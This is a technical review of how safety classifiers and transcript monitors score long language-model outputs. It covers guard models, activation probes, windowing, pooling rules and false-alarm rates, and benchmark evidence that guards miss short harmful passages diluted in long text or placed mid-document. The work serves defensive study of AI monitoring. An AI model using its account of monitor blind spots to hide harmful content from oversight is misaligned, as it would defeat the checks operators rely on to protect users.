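# Segmentation granularity in safety classifiers: finding short harmful passages in long model outputs

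## What does a safety classifier score when the output is long?

A safety classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text is harmful. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use such classifiers alongside the model. One may check what the user sends, and another what the model writes. If the estimate is high enough, the surrounding software withholds the text, stops the model mid-answer or sends the case to a human reviewer.

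A developer can have a safety classifier give a long answer a single score, or split the answer into passages, sentences or even tokens (the words or word fragments a language model reads and writes) and score each one. The size of the scored piece is the segmentation granularity. The choice matters little for a two-sentence answer, but an answer of several thousand words may contain only one harmful paragraph. Granularity helps determine which harmful passages the classifier catches and how often it flags harmless text.

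### Three kinds of classifier

A guard model is a language model trained to label a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern in 2023 by taking in a written list of hazards along with the conversation and writing out a verdict. Qwen3Guard, described in Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), adds a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can count as safe or as unsafe. One variant of Qwen3Guard judges a finished response, and the other has an extra output layer that scores each token as the main model produces it, which is called streaming. Developers have trained most guards on short text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), for example, used sequences of at most 2,048 tokens. Models that reason before they answer can easily exceed that limit because they write thousands of tokens of intermediate text, as Chen,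 Wu and Hu note in *LongGuard* (2026). Any part of that text may be harmful.

A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that doesn't need a second language model. Its input is the monitored model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for every token it processes. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic, but it must cope with whatever length of text the model handles. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wanted probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, even in very long prompts, but trained them on shorter prompts because long ones required much more computation. Their probes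 check only inputs, while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also apply probes to the model's answers.

The third kind, the transcript monitor, is a language model prompted to judge an agent's transcript. An agent here means a language model that carries out a task over many steps, running commands and reading the results. Its transcript contains its messages, its actions and the output of its tools. The monitor requires no special training. With the prompt in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), it writes an assessment of an agent's planned steps and ends with a suspicion score from 0 to 100, where 50 means complete uncertainty. A coding agent's transcript often exceeds 500,000 tokens, about as much text as several novels, and the dangerous action in it may be a single command.

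### Four separate choices

Terms such as "token-level guard" or "sentence-level guard" usually refer to the unit, which is the piece of text that gets a score. Developers separately choose which text the classifier can read while scoring the unit, which text carries the label in training, and which text the system blocks or reports after an alarm. The literature often uses one term for all four.

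An invented example shows how much two classifiers' scores can differ. A user asks for a short profile of an actress, and the model writes four sentences. Both classifiers score them from 0 (surely safe) to 1 (surely harmful).

| The output, sentence by sentence | Score from reading that sentence alone | Score from reading everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mara Voss grew up in Lund and joined the city theatre in 2011. | 0.02 | 0.02 |
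| She moved last spring and has asked newspapers not to print her address. | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| It is the yellow house at 9 Quay Street. | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Her next play opens at the city theatre in March. | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Classifiers that produce one score per sentence are usually called sentence-level, but they can differ in how much text they read for each score. One may read only the sentence itself, while another reads the prefix, meaning the whole response up to that point. A remark about a yellow house can look harmless alone but disclose a private address when read as part of the prefix. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard of the second kind, which reads the user's query and the full prefix at each sentence boundary, then returns a verdict.

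The theatre announcement in the last row is harmless, but a classifier that reads the prefix still marks it unsafe because it scores the whole response so far, including the address. Such scores can locate the onset, the point at which harmful content first appears, but they do not show where the harmful passage ends.

If this response goes into a training set, an annotator could mark the whole response as unsafe, or only its third sentence. Cunningham and colleagues have labels for whole exchanges (the user's message plus the model's answer), although their probe has to make a prediction at every token. Lenin and colleagues instead record where the unsafe content begins, and label every token before that point safe and every token from it onward unsafe. A whole-text label takes much less work to collect, but it doesn't show which words made the text unsafe, so that has to be inferred during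 training.

Designers must also decide what happens after an alarm. Yu and colleagues hold each sentence in a buffer until the guard has cleared it, so a reader of the profile would see the first two sentences but never the third. In other systems, the alarm only starts a second check. In a cascade, a classifier that needs little computation screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more, so a first-stage alarm over a harmless answer uses some extra computation but does not interrupt the user. A transcript monitor may simply report the transcript, and a human then has to look for the relevant line.

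Four published designs show how freely the choices combine:

| Design | Text that gets a score | Text the classifier may read | Text that carried the training label | Text the system acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level guard of Lenin and colleagues | each token of the response | the prompt and the response so far | each token, by its place before or after the onset | the rest of the response, or all of it, as the application decides |
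| Sentence-level guard of Yu and colleagues | the response at each sentence boundary | the query and the response so far | full conversations, then prefixes that end at a sentence | the sentence in the buffer and whatever would follow |
| First-stage probe of Cunningham and colleagues | each token | the exchange so far | the whole exchange | the exchange, which goes to a costlier classifier |
| Chunked detection of Chen and colleagues | each segment of 64 to 512 words | that segment only | mostly short prompts and responses | the whole text |

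The first and third designs use the same unit, but their labels covered different things. The fourth is the only design in which the scored text is the same as the readable text.

### Windows, pooling and thresholds

In windowing, the classifier divides a long output into stretches of fixed length, called windows, and scores each one separately. The stride is the distance between the starts of successive windows. With 1,000-token windows, a stride of 1,000 divides a 6,000-token response into six adjacent windows, and a harmful passage may be split between two of them. A stride of 500 gives eleven overlapping windows and nearly doubles the work, but any passage of up to 500 tokens fits entirely within at least one window.

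Classifiers that score text in windows don't always cover all of it. The prompt guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) checks a single window while the user waits, and can slide its window over a longer input in the background. Its successor for responses, HaloGuard 2.0, scores two windows when a response is too long for it, one at the start and one at the end, which together cover about twice the training length. Neither window would include a passage in the middle of a 10,000-token response.

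When a classifier scores a text in separate units, a pooling rule combines those scores into one score for the whole text. Suppose a classifier scores each of the forty sentences in a response, giving the single harmful sentence 0.95 and each of the others 0.05.

- The mean of all forty scores is about 0.07.
- The average of the five highest, a top-K average with K set to 5, is 0.23.
- The maximum is 0.95.

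The sentence scores are the same in each case, so whether the response looks alarming depends only on the pooling rule. McKenzie and colleagues also tried intermediate rules, including the maximum of rolling means, which averages the scores inside a short moving window and keeps the highest average, and weighted averages, in which the probe learns how much each token should count.

To turn a score into a decision, the system raises an alarm, or flags the text, when the score reaches a threshold. Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold on a separate set of examples by minimising a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, with the most weight on alarms over harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues instead calibrated an early version of their system to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. HaloGuard 1.0 has a separate threshold for each hazard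 label.

Under the OR rule, the system flags the whole text if any one unit scores above the threshold. This is equivalent to taking the maximum score and then applying the threshold. Papers about windows tend to call it the OR rule, while papers about probes tend to call it max pooling. Rules used in practice are often a little more cautious. HaloGuard 2.0 flags a response when one token reaches 0.975 or two tokens in a row reach 0.70, so a single moderate score does not trigger a flag, but a very short harmful answer still can.

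### Recall and the two false-alarm rates

Recall is the fraction of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and the harmful texts it doesn't flag are misses. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it, so a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Under the OR rule, recall per text can credit a classifier for flagging the wrong sentence. If the classifier misses the address in the profile of Mara Voss but flags a harmless sentence elsewhere in it, the response still counts as caught, even though a reviewer who opens the flagged sentence will find nothing harmful.

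The larger difficulty is that "items" can refer to units or to whole texts. A false-alarm rate per unit counts harmless windows, sentences or tokens, while a rate per text counts harmless responses or transcripts. If a classifier flags 50 sentences across a set of 100 harmless responses, each 50 sentences long, its rate per sentence is 1% (50 of 5,000). Under the OR rule, its rate per response depends on where the flagged sentences are, and is 1% if they are all in one response but 50% if each is in a different response.

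By the same reasoning, if every text has *n* units and the rate per unit is *r*, the rate per text under the OR rule is between *r* and *n* times *r* (or 100%, if that is smaller). These limits are far apart for long texts, and where the rate falls between them depends on how the errors cluster. A legitimate answer to a nurse about overdose thresholds might set off false alarms in many sentences of the same response. Errors over stray words, such as "shoot" in photography advice, would probably be spread across many responses.

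If one developer reports false alarms on 1% of sentences and another reports them on 5% of responses, readers can't tell which system is better. For users, the first may be five times better or ten times worse. Even two rates per text are comparable only if the texts are of similar length, since the OR rule has more chances to raise a false alarm on a longer harmless text. In their streaming tests, Yu and colleagues measure false alarms per text, counting a safe response as a false alarm if the guard flags it at any prefix. This is close to what a user would notice, because one alarm is enough to interrupt an answer.

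### The trade

The harmful passage is the contiguous stretch of text that makes an output harmful, and the harmful share is its length divided by the length of the whole output. In the profile of the actress, nine of the 45 words reveal the address, so the harmful share is one fifth. In a 9,000-word report, the same nine words would be one thousandth. Scoring text in larger units can therefore cause a classifier to miss a short harmful passage. Dilution is the recall a classifier loses because the harmful share falls, separate from any loss caused by length itself. Guard models lose recall on short harmful passages in long text.

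When a text is split into smaller units, a short harmful passage makes up a large share of at least one of them. But more units mean more chances of a false alarm, so the false alarm rate per text tends to rise under the OR rule. Smaller units can also separate a passage from its context, as in the yellow house example. Context may also make a passage look less harmful. For example, a paragraph that looks like instructions for a crime may belong to a police training manual whose title is three windows back.

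A classifier that reads the whole prefix while scoring each sentence may solve this problem for short responses. But by the five-hundredth sentence, it is again reading a very long text with perhaps one harmful line. Although it scores only one sentence at a time, the harmful share of what it reads is as low as before.

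## Do whole-document scores miss short harmful passages?

Most guard models miss short harmful passages once the text is long enough. Chen and colleagues placed short passages, already labelled safe or unsafe, inside long stretches of harmless text and had guard models judge each text as a whole. On average, the models flagged 76.0% of the harmful texts at 256 words and 25.1% at 32,768 words.

The passages came from 17 safety benchmarks, whose average prompt length ranges from about 10 to 180 words and average response length from 60 to 270. For filler, the researchers sampled 500,000 English Wikipedia articles, cut them into chunks of at most 2,048 characters and discarded any chunk that at least one guard in a panel marked unsafe. They built texts of eight lengths, each double the last, and put the passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. Every passage appears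 twice, once among random chunks and once among chunks on a related subject. That makes 30,400 texts, of which 17,600 contain a harmful passage. A little over a third are responses and the rest are prompts.

The test covered 13 guards. Two of them, both versions of Qwen3Guard, ran twice, once counting "controversial" as unsafe (strict) and once counting it as safe (loose), which made 15 configurations. The averages above use the strict settings. Across all 15 configurations, recall fell from 73.1% to 23.0%.

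| Guard model | Recall at 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False alarms per text, shortest → longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 18.9% → 20.1% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 32.8% → 22.2% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4% | 78.5% | 63.3% | 50.2% | 44.5% | 18.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | 15.3% → 4.8% |
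| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose | 56.5% | 44.5% | 39.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% | 3.6% → 1.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 7.9% → 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.3% → 0.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 16.3% → 43.1% |
| Mean of the thirteen guards | 76.0% | 63.7% | 44.9% | 32.6% | 25.1% | 14.3% → 13.6% |

About 60% of the average loss has already happened at 4,096 words, a length that a reasoning model can reach in a single answer.

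The average false-alarm rate hardly changed because the rate rose in some configurations and fell in others. It fell in 11 of the 15, as the guard drifted towards calling everything safe. Some of the lost recall is therefore due to where the threshold sits. In its strict setting, Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 33.5% of the harmful texts at 32,768 words, with false alarms on 4.8% of the harmless ones. In its loose setting, it flagged 56.5% of the harmful texts at 256 words, with a similar false-alarm rate of 3.6%. On that comparison, the guard lost roughly 25 points of recall instead of 54. An operator willing to accept the original 15% false-alarm rate could in principle recover much of the rest by lowering the threshold for long texts.

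In the other four configurations the false-alarm rate rose, mainly because the guards stopped producing readable verdicts. At the longest length, 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs and 36.0% of NemotronGuardV3's did not follow the required format. Chen and colleagues counted each of these as a miss if the text was harmful and a false alarm if it was harmless. This accounts for most of WildGuard's 43% false-alarm rate, but it can't account for its recall. WildGuard flagged only about one harmful text in a thousand, so nearly all of its readable verdicts on harmful texts must have been "safe". An operator can at least see when output is malformed and could send every such case to a second check.

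ShieldGemma's zeros are partly due to its limit on input length. Its base model, Gemma 2, has a context window (the longest input it can handle) of 8,192 tokens, according to shipWr3ck's forum thread *Context length of the model?*, and a 16,384-word text is at least twice that long. But ShieldGemma's recall had already dropped to 6.7% at 4,096 words, which should fit.

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard had the smallest loss, at 14.8 points, and malformed output, at 6.5%, may explain part of it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes a model that reasons from a written policy before it assigns a label. That reasoning may not explain the smaller loss, because GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning also write out their reasoning, and they lost 44 and 63 points. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is also the largest of the thirteen models, so its size may matter as much as its method.

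### Dilution or length?

A guard could miss a 100-word harmful passage in a 32,768-word text because the passage is only 0.3% of the text, or because the text is long. To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues made another 8,800 texts by repeating a harmful passage until it filled the whole length. The harmful share is then 100% at any length, so dilution can't explain any loss of recall. Recall still fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a drop of 17.9 points, compared with 50.9 points for passages in Wikipedia filler.

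If the two effects are additive, dilution accounts for about 33 of the 51 points and length for 18. This division is rough. Unlike ordinary long text, the control repeats the same request three hundred times. It therefore has copies at the start and the end, where guards tend to detect best, and gives the guard hundreds of chances to detect the request, so it may understate the effect of length. On the other hand, the 18 points probably include failures such as ShieldGemma's, which a longer context window would prevent.

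Recall also closely tracks the harmful passage's share of the text. When the passage made up at least half of the text, the guards flagged 73.7% of harmful prompts and 83.5% of harmful responses. When it made up less than 0.5%, they flagged 31.7% of the prompts and 33.6% of the responses. But the smallest shares in this benchmark occur mostly in the longest texts, so these figures again don't separate the effect of share from that of length. A cleaner test would vary the share while holding length fixed.

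*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) ran such a test on general-purpose models instead of guards. The researchers filled prompts of 600, 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens with numbered sentences, mostly from social media posts and Wikipedia comments, and made 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of each prompt harmful. They told small versions of LLaMA-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral to list the numbers of the harmful sentences, and repeated each setting 128 times with fresh sentences. At every length, the models found a larger fraction of the harmful sentences when more of the prompt was harmful. Qwen-2.5 and Mistral, which accept longer prompts than LLaMA-3, showed the same pattern at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens.

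Recall on harmful sentences kept rising up to a harmful share of 0.5, and so did precision, the fraction of alarms that are correct. The study's headline result, that performance peaks at a share of 0.25, seems to contradict this, but it refers only to macro-F1. F1 combines recall and precision, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for harmful sentences with the F1 for harmless ones. Macro-F1 stalled or fell beyond 0.25 because the models mislabelled more of the harmless sentences.

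Of these measures, only recall is direct evidence of dilution. Precision rises with the share of harmful sentences even if the classifier doesn't change. For example, a classifier that catches 80% of harmful sentences and flags 10% of harmless ones has a precision of 30% when one sentence in twenty is harmful, and 89% when half of them are.

In another experiment, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Recall fell again, although the models still listed about the right number of sentences. They were better at estimating how many sentences were harmful than at identifying which ones, so a system that only has to flag the whole prompt might do better than these recall figures suggest. When the models judged sentences one at a time, they had higher recall but raised more false alarms. LLaMA-3, for example, caught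 98% of toxic comments with a precision of 28%.

Researchers disagree about whether length alone lowers a model's performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports an experiment with masking, which hides chosen tokens from the model but leaves a gap where they were. With 30,000 distracting tokens masked between the evidence and the question, performance still dropped by at least 7.9%. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated the procedure and attributes the loss to the gap, arguing that models never encounter such long gaps in training. Liu's main task was to retrieve a four-digit code that appears once in the text. At 32,000 tokens, masking the filler lowered one small model's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy.

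Retrieval accuracy did fall, to between 11% and 21%, when the filler consisted of competing statements in the same form as the evidence, some giving a different code for the same key.

Filtered Wikipedia text should also be neutral filler, yet adding it made the guards miss half of the harmful texts. The difference may come from what the models were asked to find. Liu's question names the target ("the secret code of the river") in words that also appear in the evidence. A guard has to check for any of a dozen or so hazards, and its instructions may share no words with the harmful passage. This comparison is only suggestive, because Liu's retrieval models had at most 3 billion parameters and the task was synthetic.

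Tests of guards also suggest that length matters less than it seems. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added harmless Wikipedia documents to 6,795 harmful queries, as a system that looks up documents before answering would. On average, the five guards they tested changed their verdict on 10.9% of the queries and 8.4% of the responses. A single document caused most of these changes, and adding up to ten caused few more, so the researchers doubt that length is the main cause.

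Their set-up probably explains much of the contrast with the Wikipedia test. When they tested responses, they added the documents to the user's query, so the response itself was no more diluted than before. Even in their tests, Llama Guard 4 got steadily worse at judging queries as more documents were added. The share of its changed verdicts that went from right to wrong rose from 55% with one document to 95% with ten.

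### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause inside six of the guards. Language models contain many attention heads, components through which one token draws information from earlier ones. A head gives each earlier token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Because the sum is fixed, every added token takes some weight from the others. Suppose a harmful passage has *m* tokens, the filler has *N*, and each passage token scores *g* higher than each filler token. The passage's share of the attention is then

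A = m·e^g / (m·e^g + N)

With *m* = 100 and *g* = 3, the passage gets 91% of the attention when there are 200 tokens of filler, but 5% when there are 40,000. For the passage to still get 91% with 40,000 tokens of filler, *g* would have to rise to about 8.3.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that, in general, if the scores stay within fixed bounds, each token's weight must shrink in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of tokens *n* grows. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in very large document collections to the same spreading. One correction it tests multiplies the scores by the logarithm of *N*, so that the gap between them grows with the input.

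In a guard, the attention that matters is from the decision token, the last token before the verdict. As the texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of this token's attention that went to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. Because the texts grew 128-fold, the passage still received much more attention for its length than the filler did, but not enough to make up for the amount of filler.

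A guard model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. It answers "unsafe" when the margin, the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe", is above zero. On harmful texts, the average margin shrank in all six guards. In several of them, it fell below zero for a large share of these texts, which the guards therefore labeled "safe".

Neither change appeared in the control texts made of repeated passages. Attention to the harmful text was higher at the longest length than at the shortest, and most margins held steady or grew. Recall on these texts still fell by 18 points across all thirteen guards, so those losses probably came from malformed output or from guards outside these six.

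Attention, margin and recall also tend to rise and fall together. Chen and colleagues computed correlations across 48 data points, from six guards at eight lengths, after controlling for length. The correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 48 points come from only six models. Controlling for length does not remove differences between models, so a guard that is strong on all three measures raises all three correlations. The researchers call the pattern consistent with a causal chain but do not claim that it proves one.

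They also tested the effect of masking parts of harmful texts of 8,192 words or more. The guards flagged 47.8% of these texts when the full text was visible. They flagged 70.2% when the researchers masked everything except the harmful passage and the guard's own template, and 24.0% when the researchers masked the passage and left an equal amount of random filler visible. Shortening the visible text therefore helps only if the harmful passage stays visible.

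The 24.0% is odd because the guards raised those alarms with the harmful passage masked. Some of their alarms on the full texts may therefore also have been unrelated to the passage. If masking itself hurts performance, as Liu found in retrieval, 70.2% may understate how well the guards could do without the filler.

The top 5% of attention heads carried between 28% and 52% of all the attention that the passage received. Comparison with the base models suggests that guard training strengthens existing heads and creates few new ones. In a narrower intervention, Chen and colleagues picked the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured the passage over the filler, and multiplied the decision token's attention to the passage in those heads by 2, 4 or 8. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change in randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

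The masking experiment is good evidence that visible filler causes much of the loss, and the amplification experiment is good evidence that attention in the chosen heads affects the verdict. It is less clear how much of the loss those heads explain. Boosting their attention eightfold recovered 6.4 points, while hiding the filler recovered more than 22. The rest of the loss may come from other heads, or from intermediate tokens that pass on weakened information about the passage. Chen and colleagues did not report the reverse experiment, which would reduce attention to the passage in a short text to see whether recall drops sharply.

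Amplifying attention to the harmful passage requires knowing where it is, and that is unknown when a guard is in use. The researchers therefore tried sharpening the softmax in the selected heads, which shifts more attention to the tokens that already receive the most. With settings chosen by text length, this raised the six guards' average F1 for harmful texts from 64.9% to 76.4% on held-out texts, but it also raised false alarms from 16.9% to 21.9% of harmless texts. Scoring the text in separate chunks raised F1 further, with still more false alarms.

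### Inserted passages and real outputs

All of the Wikipedia results depend on passages pasted into text that somebody else wrote, and it isn't clear which way this biases them. An abrupt change of subject might make a passage easier to detect, a possibility that Ghorbanpour and Fraser raise about their own prompts, which have no narrative for a model to follow. But in the Wikipedia test, recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher when the filler was on a related subject, so natural surroundings may make a passage slightly easier for a guard to detect.

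For prompts, the correct label can also be unclear. A one-line request for something dangerous is no longer clearly a request when it is placed in the middle of an encyclopedia article, so a guard that classifies the prompt as safe is arguably not wrong. This is less of a problem for responses, because harmful instructions remain usable wherever they appear.

Filtering the filler also introduces a bias. Chen and colleagues drew the filtering panel from the same list as the guards they tested, and kept only chunks that no guard on the panel had flagged. Real long documents contain plenty of innocent text that guards do flag, such as accounts of wars or drug trials, so the flat average false-alarm rate in the Wikipedia test is probably too optimistic.

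A smaller repeat used 800 of the passages with three other kinds of filler, again on six guards:

| Filler | Recall at 256 words | 2,048 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chatbot conversations | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| Source code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% |

Recall fell in every case, so the effect does not depend on English encyclopedia prose. The losses were between 33 and 41 points, somewhat smaller than the roughly 50 points that the same six guards lost with English Wikipedia. The ranking of the three fillers may be partly chance, because there were only about fifty harmful passages at each length.

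The passage's position mattered more than the filler's subject. In prompts of 16,384 words, recall was 31 points higher for passages at either end than for passages further in. In responses, recall was higher only for passages at the start, and was about as low at the very end as in the middle. Ghorbanpour and Fraser likewise found that LLaMA-3 detected harmful sentences best in the first third of a prompt and worst in the last. This is a problem for checking model outputs, because an answer can easily start out harmless and become harmful later.

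Detectors can behave differently on naturally long responses than on padded ones. *TRACE* (2026) presents a streaming detector and groups unpadded responses by length. Its results show that recall and false alarms can both be higher on longer responses, and that an average false-alarm rate can hide a concentration of false alarms on long responses. This comparison does not test dilution, because a naturally long harmful response may be harmful throughout.

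Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) report the best result on long texts in *AprielGuard*. They trained their guard on examples of up to 32,000 tokens. For the test, they inserted harmful material into incident reports, long conversations and similar documents of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, trying to keep each document coherent. On 282 such texts, about half of them harmful, the guard had a recall of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. When it wrote out its reasoning first, recall dropped to 78%.

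If the 96% result can be repeated on other tests, much of the loss in other guards may come from training on short text, and better training could prevent it. But the developers built the test themselves, and more than half of the documents were under 16,000 tokens. Kasundra and colleagues don't report any other guard's score on the same documents, so the harmful material may simply have been easier to detect.

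## How do windows change recall and false alarms?

Cutting a long text into windows, scoring each one separately and applying the OR rule restores much of the recall that guards lose on whole texts, but also causes more false alarms. A 100-word passage makes up about 20% of a 512-word window, however long the whole text is.

### Which passages fit inside a window

Let *W* be the window length and *S* the stride, both in tokens. Since a new window begins every *S* tokens, some window always begins at most *S* − 1 tokens before the harmful passage does. In the worst case, that window has *W* − (*S* − 1) tokens left when the passage starts. A passage of *h* tokens is therefore sure to fall whole inside a window if

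h ≤ W − S + 1

A text of *N* tokens needs about *N*/*S* windows of *W* tokens each, so the classifier processes about *N* × *W*/*S* tokens, or *W*/*S* times as many as in a single pass.

*HaloGuard 1.0*, whose guard checks prompts only, gives a 1,024-token window with a 512-token stride as an example. Any passage of up to 513 tokens then fits whole inside some window, for about twice the work of a single pass. Other strides with the same window would give:

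| Stride | Windows for a 10,000-token text | Longest passage sure to fit whole | Approximate work, relative to one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 10 | 1 token | 1.0 |
| 768 | 13 | 257 tokens | 1.3 |
| 512 | 19 | 513 tokens | 2.0 |
| 256 | 37 | 769 tokens | 4.0 |
| 128 | 72 | 897 tokens | 8.0 |

Halving the stride from 1,024 to 512 tokens adds 512 tokens to the longest passage guaranteed to fit in one window, and requires the equivalent of one more pass over the output. Halving it again to 256 adds only 256 tokens and requires two more passes.

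With no overlap, only a single-token passage is guaranteed to fit in one window, because a boundary may fall anywhere. But most short passages aren't split. If a 100-token passage starts at a random point, adjacent 1,024-token windows split it about 10% of the time. Even when they do, at least half of it lies in one window. With a stride of half the window, at least three quarters of any passage up to the full window length lies in one window. Whether part of a passage is enough to detect it depends on the content, since a classifier may still flag half of a list of instructions but miss half of an address.

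The HaloGuard paper also describes a larger setting, with a 4,096-token window and a 2,048-token stride, which covers a 10,000-token input in about four passes. Any passage of up to 2,049 tokens fits entirely within at least one window, and the ratio of work is the same as in the smaller setting. However, the guard's training inputs were at most 1,200 tokens long, so these windows would be more than three times as long as any of them. A 100-token passage would also make up only 2.4% of the window, compared with 10% of the smaller one.

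The ratio *W*/*S* leaves out the guard's instructions, which accompany every window. If they take up *c* tokens, the guard processes about (*W* + *c*)/*S* tokens for each token of text. With 300 tokens of instructions, that is 2.6 tokens for half-overlapping 1,024-token windows and 5.7 for adjacent 64-token windows. But token counts overstate the computation and time that short windows need relative to one very long pass, because attention computation grows with the square of the input length and separate windows can run in parallel.

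### Chunk sizes in moderation software

NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, a page about its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, gives a default of 200 new tokens per check, with 50 tokens carried over from the previous chunk. After the first chunk, each check covers a 250-token window, and the window moves forward 200 tokens at a time. The classifier therefore processes 1.25 times as many tokens as in a single pass, and only passages of up to 51 tokens, or about two sentences, are certain to fit entirely within one window. NVIDIA also lists a faster setting with 50 new tokens and 20 carried over, which lowers that limit to 21 tokens, and a "safety-first" setting with 300 and 75, which raises it to 76.

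NVIDIA presents chunk size as a choice about delay, since larger chunks mean fewer checks but a longer wait for the first text. By default, the user receives each chunk before it is checked, so an alarm ends the answer but can't retract the tokens already shown. This is an OR rule, because a single alarm ends the stream. A 4,000-token answer goes through 20 checks, but NVIDIA's page doesn't cover how this affects false alarms.

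Other services work differently:

- Microsoft offers an asynchronous filter for streamed text and guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating content. This limits the delay and does not specify the size of the scored unit.
- Cisco describes a gateway that rescans the accumulated text whenever it has grown by at least 500 characters. It searches for fixed text patterns and does not call a language model on each chunk, so filler can't dilute a match.
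- OpenAI returns moderation scores for a streamed response only after the full output is available. A developer who wants scores for separate passages has to cut up the text and submit the pieces.

### Recall recovered by chunking

Chen and colleagues tested windows, which they call chunked detection, on their texts with Wikipedia filler. They cut each text into non-overlapping segments of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words and applied the OR rule. The 64-word segments probably split most of the harmful passages, since typical responses in the source benchmarks are 60 to 270 words long.

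The best segment size depended on the guard, the length of the text and whether the text was a prompt or a response. The researchers therefore chose a segment size, or no segmentation, for each combination using 70% of the harmful and harmless passages, and tested on the remaining 30%. In use, the guard first judges the whole text. If the verdict is "unsafe", it stands. Otherwise, the system looks up the segment size for that combination and checks the segments.

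On the held-out texts, this method raised the average F1 of six guards from 64.9% to 82.0%. Without segments, F1 fell from 82.7% at 256 words to 40.2% at 32,768 words, while with segments it fell only from 85.0% to 79.4%. Most of the gain came from splitting the text into segments. Using the best single segment size for all lengths gave 80.4%, and keeping the whole-text "unsafe" verdicts added only about 0.2 points.

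The guards that had lost the most recall gained the most from segmentation. Llama Guard 3 rose from 50.0% to 77.4%, and NemotronGuardV3 from 53.8% to 82.8%. PolyGuard rose only from 80.8% to 82.8%, and its average change over five test sets was −0.08 points. It had already flagged 87% of harmful texts at 4,096 words, so segmentation could recover little. On two sets of padded responses, its F1 fell.

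Compared with a single pass, the procedure processed 1.4 times as many tokens at 256 words and 2.9 times as many at 32,768 words. Of that 2.9, the first pass over the whole text accounts for 1 and the segments for at least another 1. Repeated instructions probably account for much of the rest.

### What F1 hides

The same procedure raised the six guards' average false-alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4% of harmless texts. F1 hardly registers this increase because of how it counts errors. If TP is the number of harmful texts flagged, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms, then

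F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

The F1 formula does not include the number of harmless texts that the guard correctly leaves alone. Harmful texts make up 58% of the benchmark, so even a high false-alarm rate produces few false alarms relative to the number of harmful texts caught. A guard that flagged everything on this benchmark would have an F1 of 73.3%, higher than the six guards' average without segments.

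The effect of segment size is clearest at 32,768 words, where each fixed size gives these averages:

| Segment size | Segments per text | F1 | False alarms per text | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 1 | 40.2% | 15.8% | 29% |
| 512 words | 64 | 77.5% | 34.9% | about 79% |
| 256 words | 128 | 78.1% | 45.4% | about 85% |
| 128 words | 256 | 77.4% | 57.7% | about 90% |
| 64 words | 512 | 76.1% | 75.5% | about 95% |

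The four approximate recall figures are calculated from the average F1, the average false-alarm rate and the benchmark's mix of harmful and harmless texts. F1 varies by only two points across the segment sizes, while false alarms more than double. Segments of 256 words have the highest F1, but they flag ten more harmless texts in every hundred than 512-word segments do. A developer who chooses the segment size by F1 on such a test set will tend to use segments that are too small for ordinary traffic.

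The 95% recall for 64-word segments probably also overstates how well the guards find harmful passages. At that setting, they flag three quarters of texts that contain nothing harmful, so many of the alarms on harmful texts may come from the Wikipedia filler.

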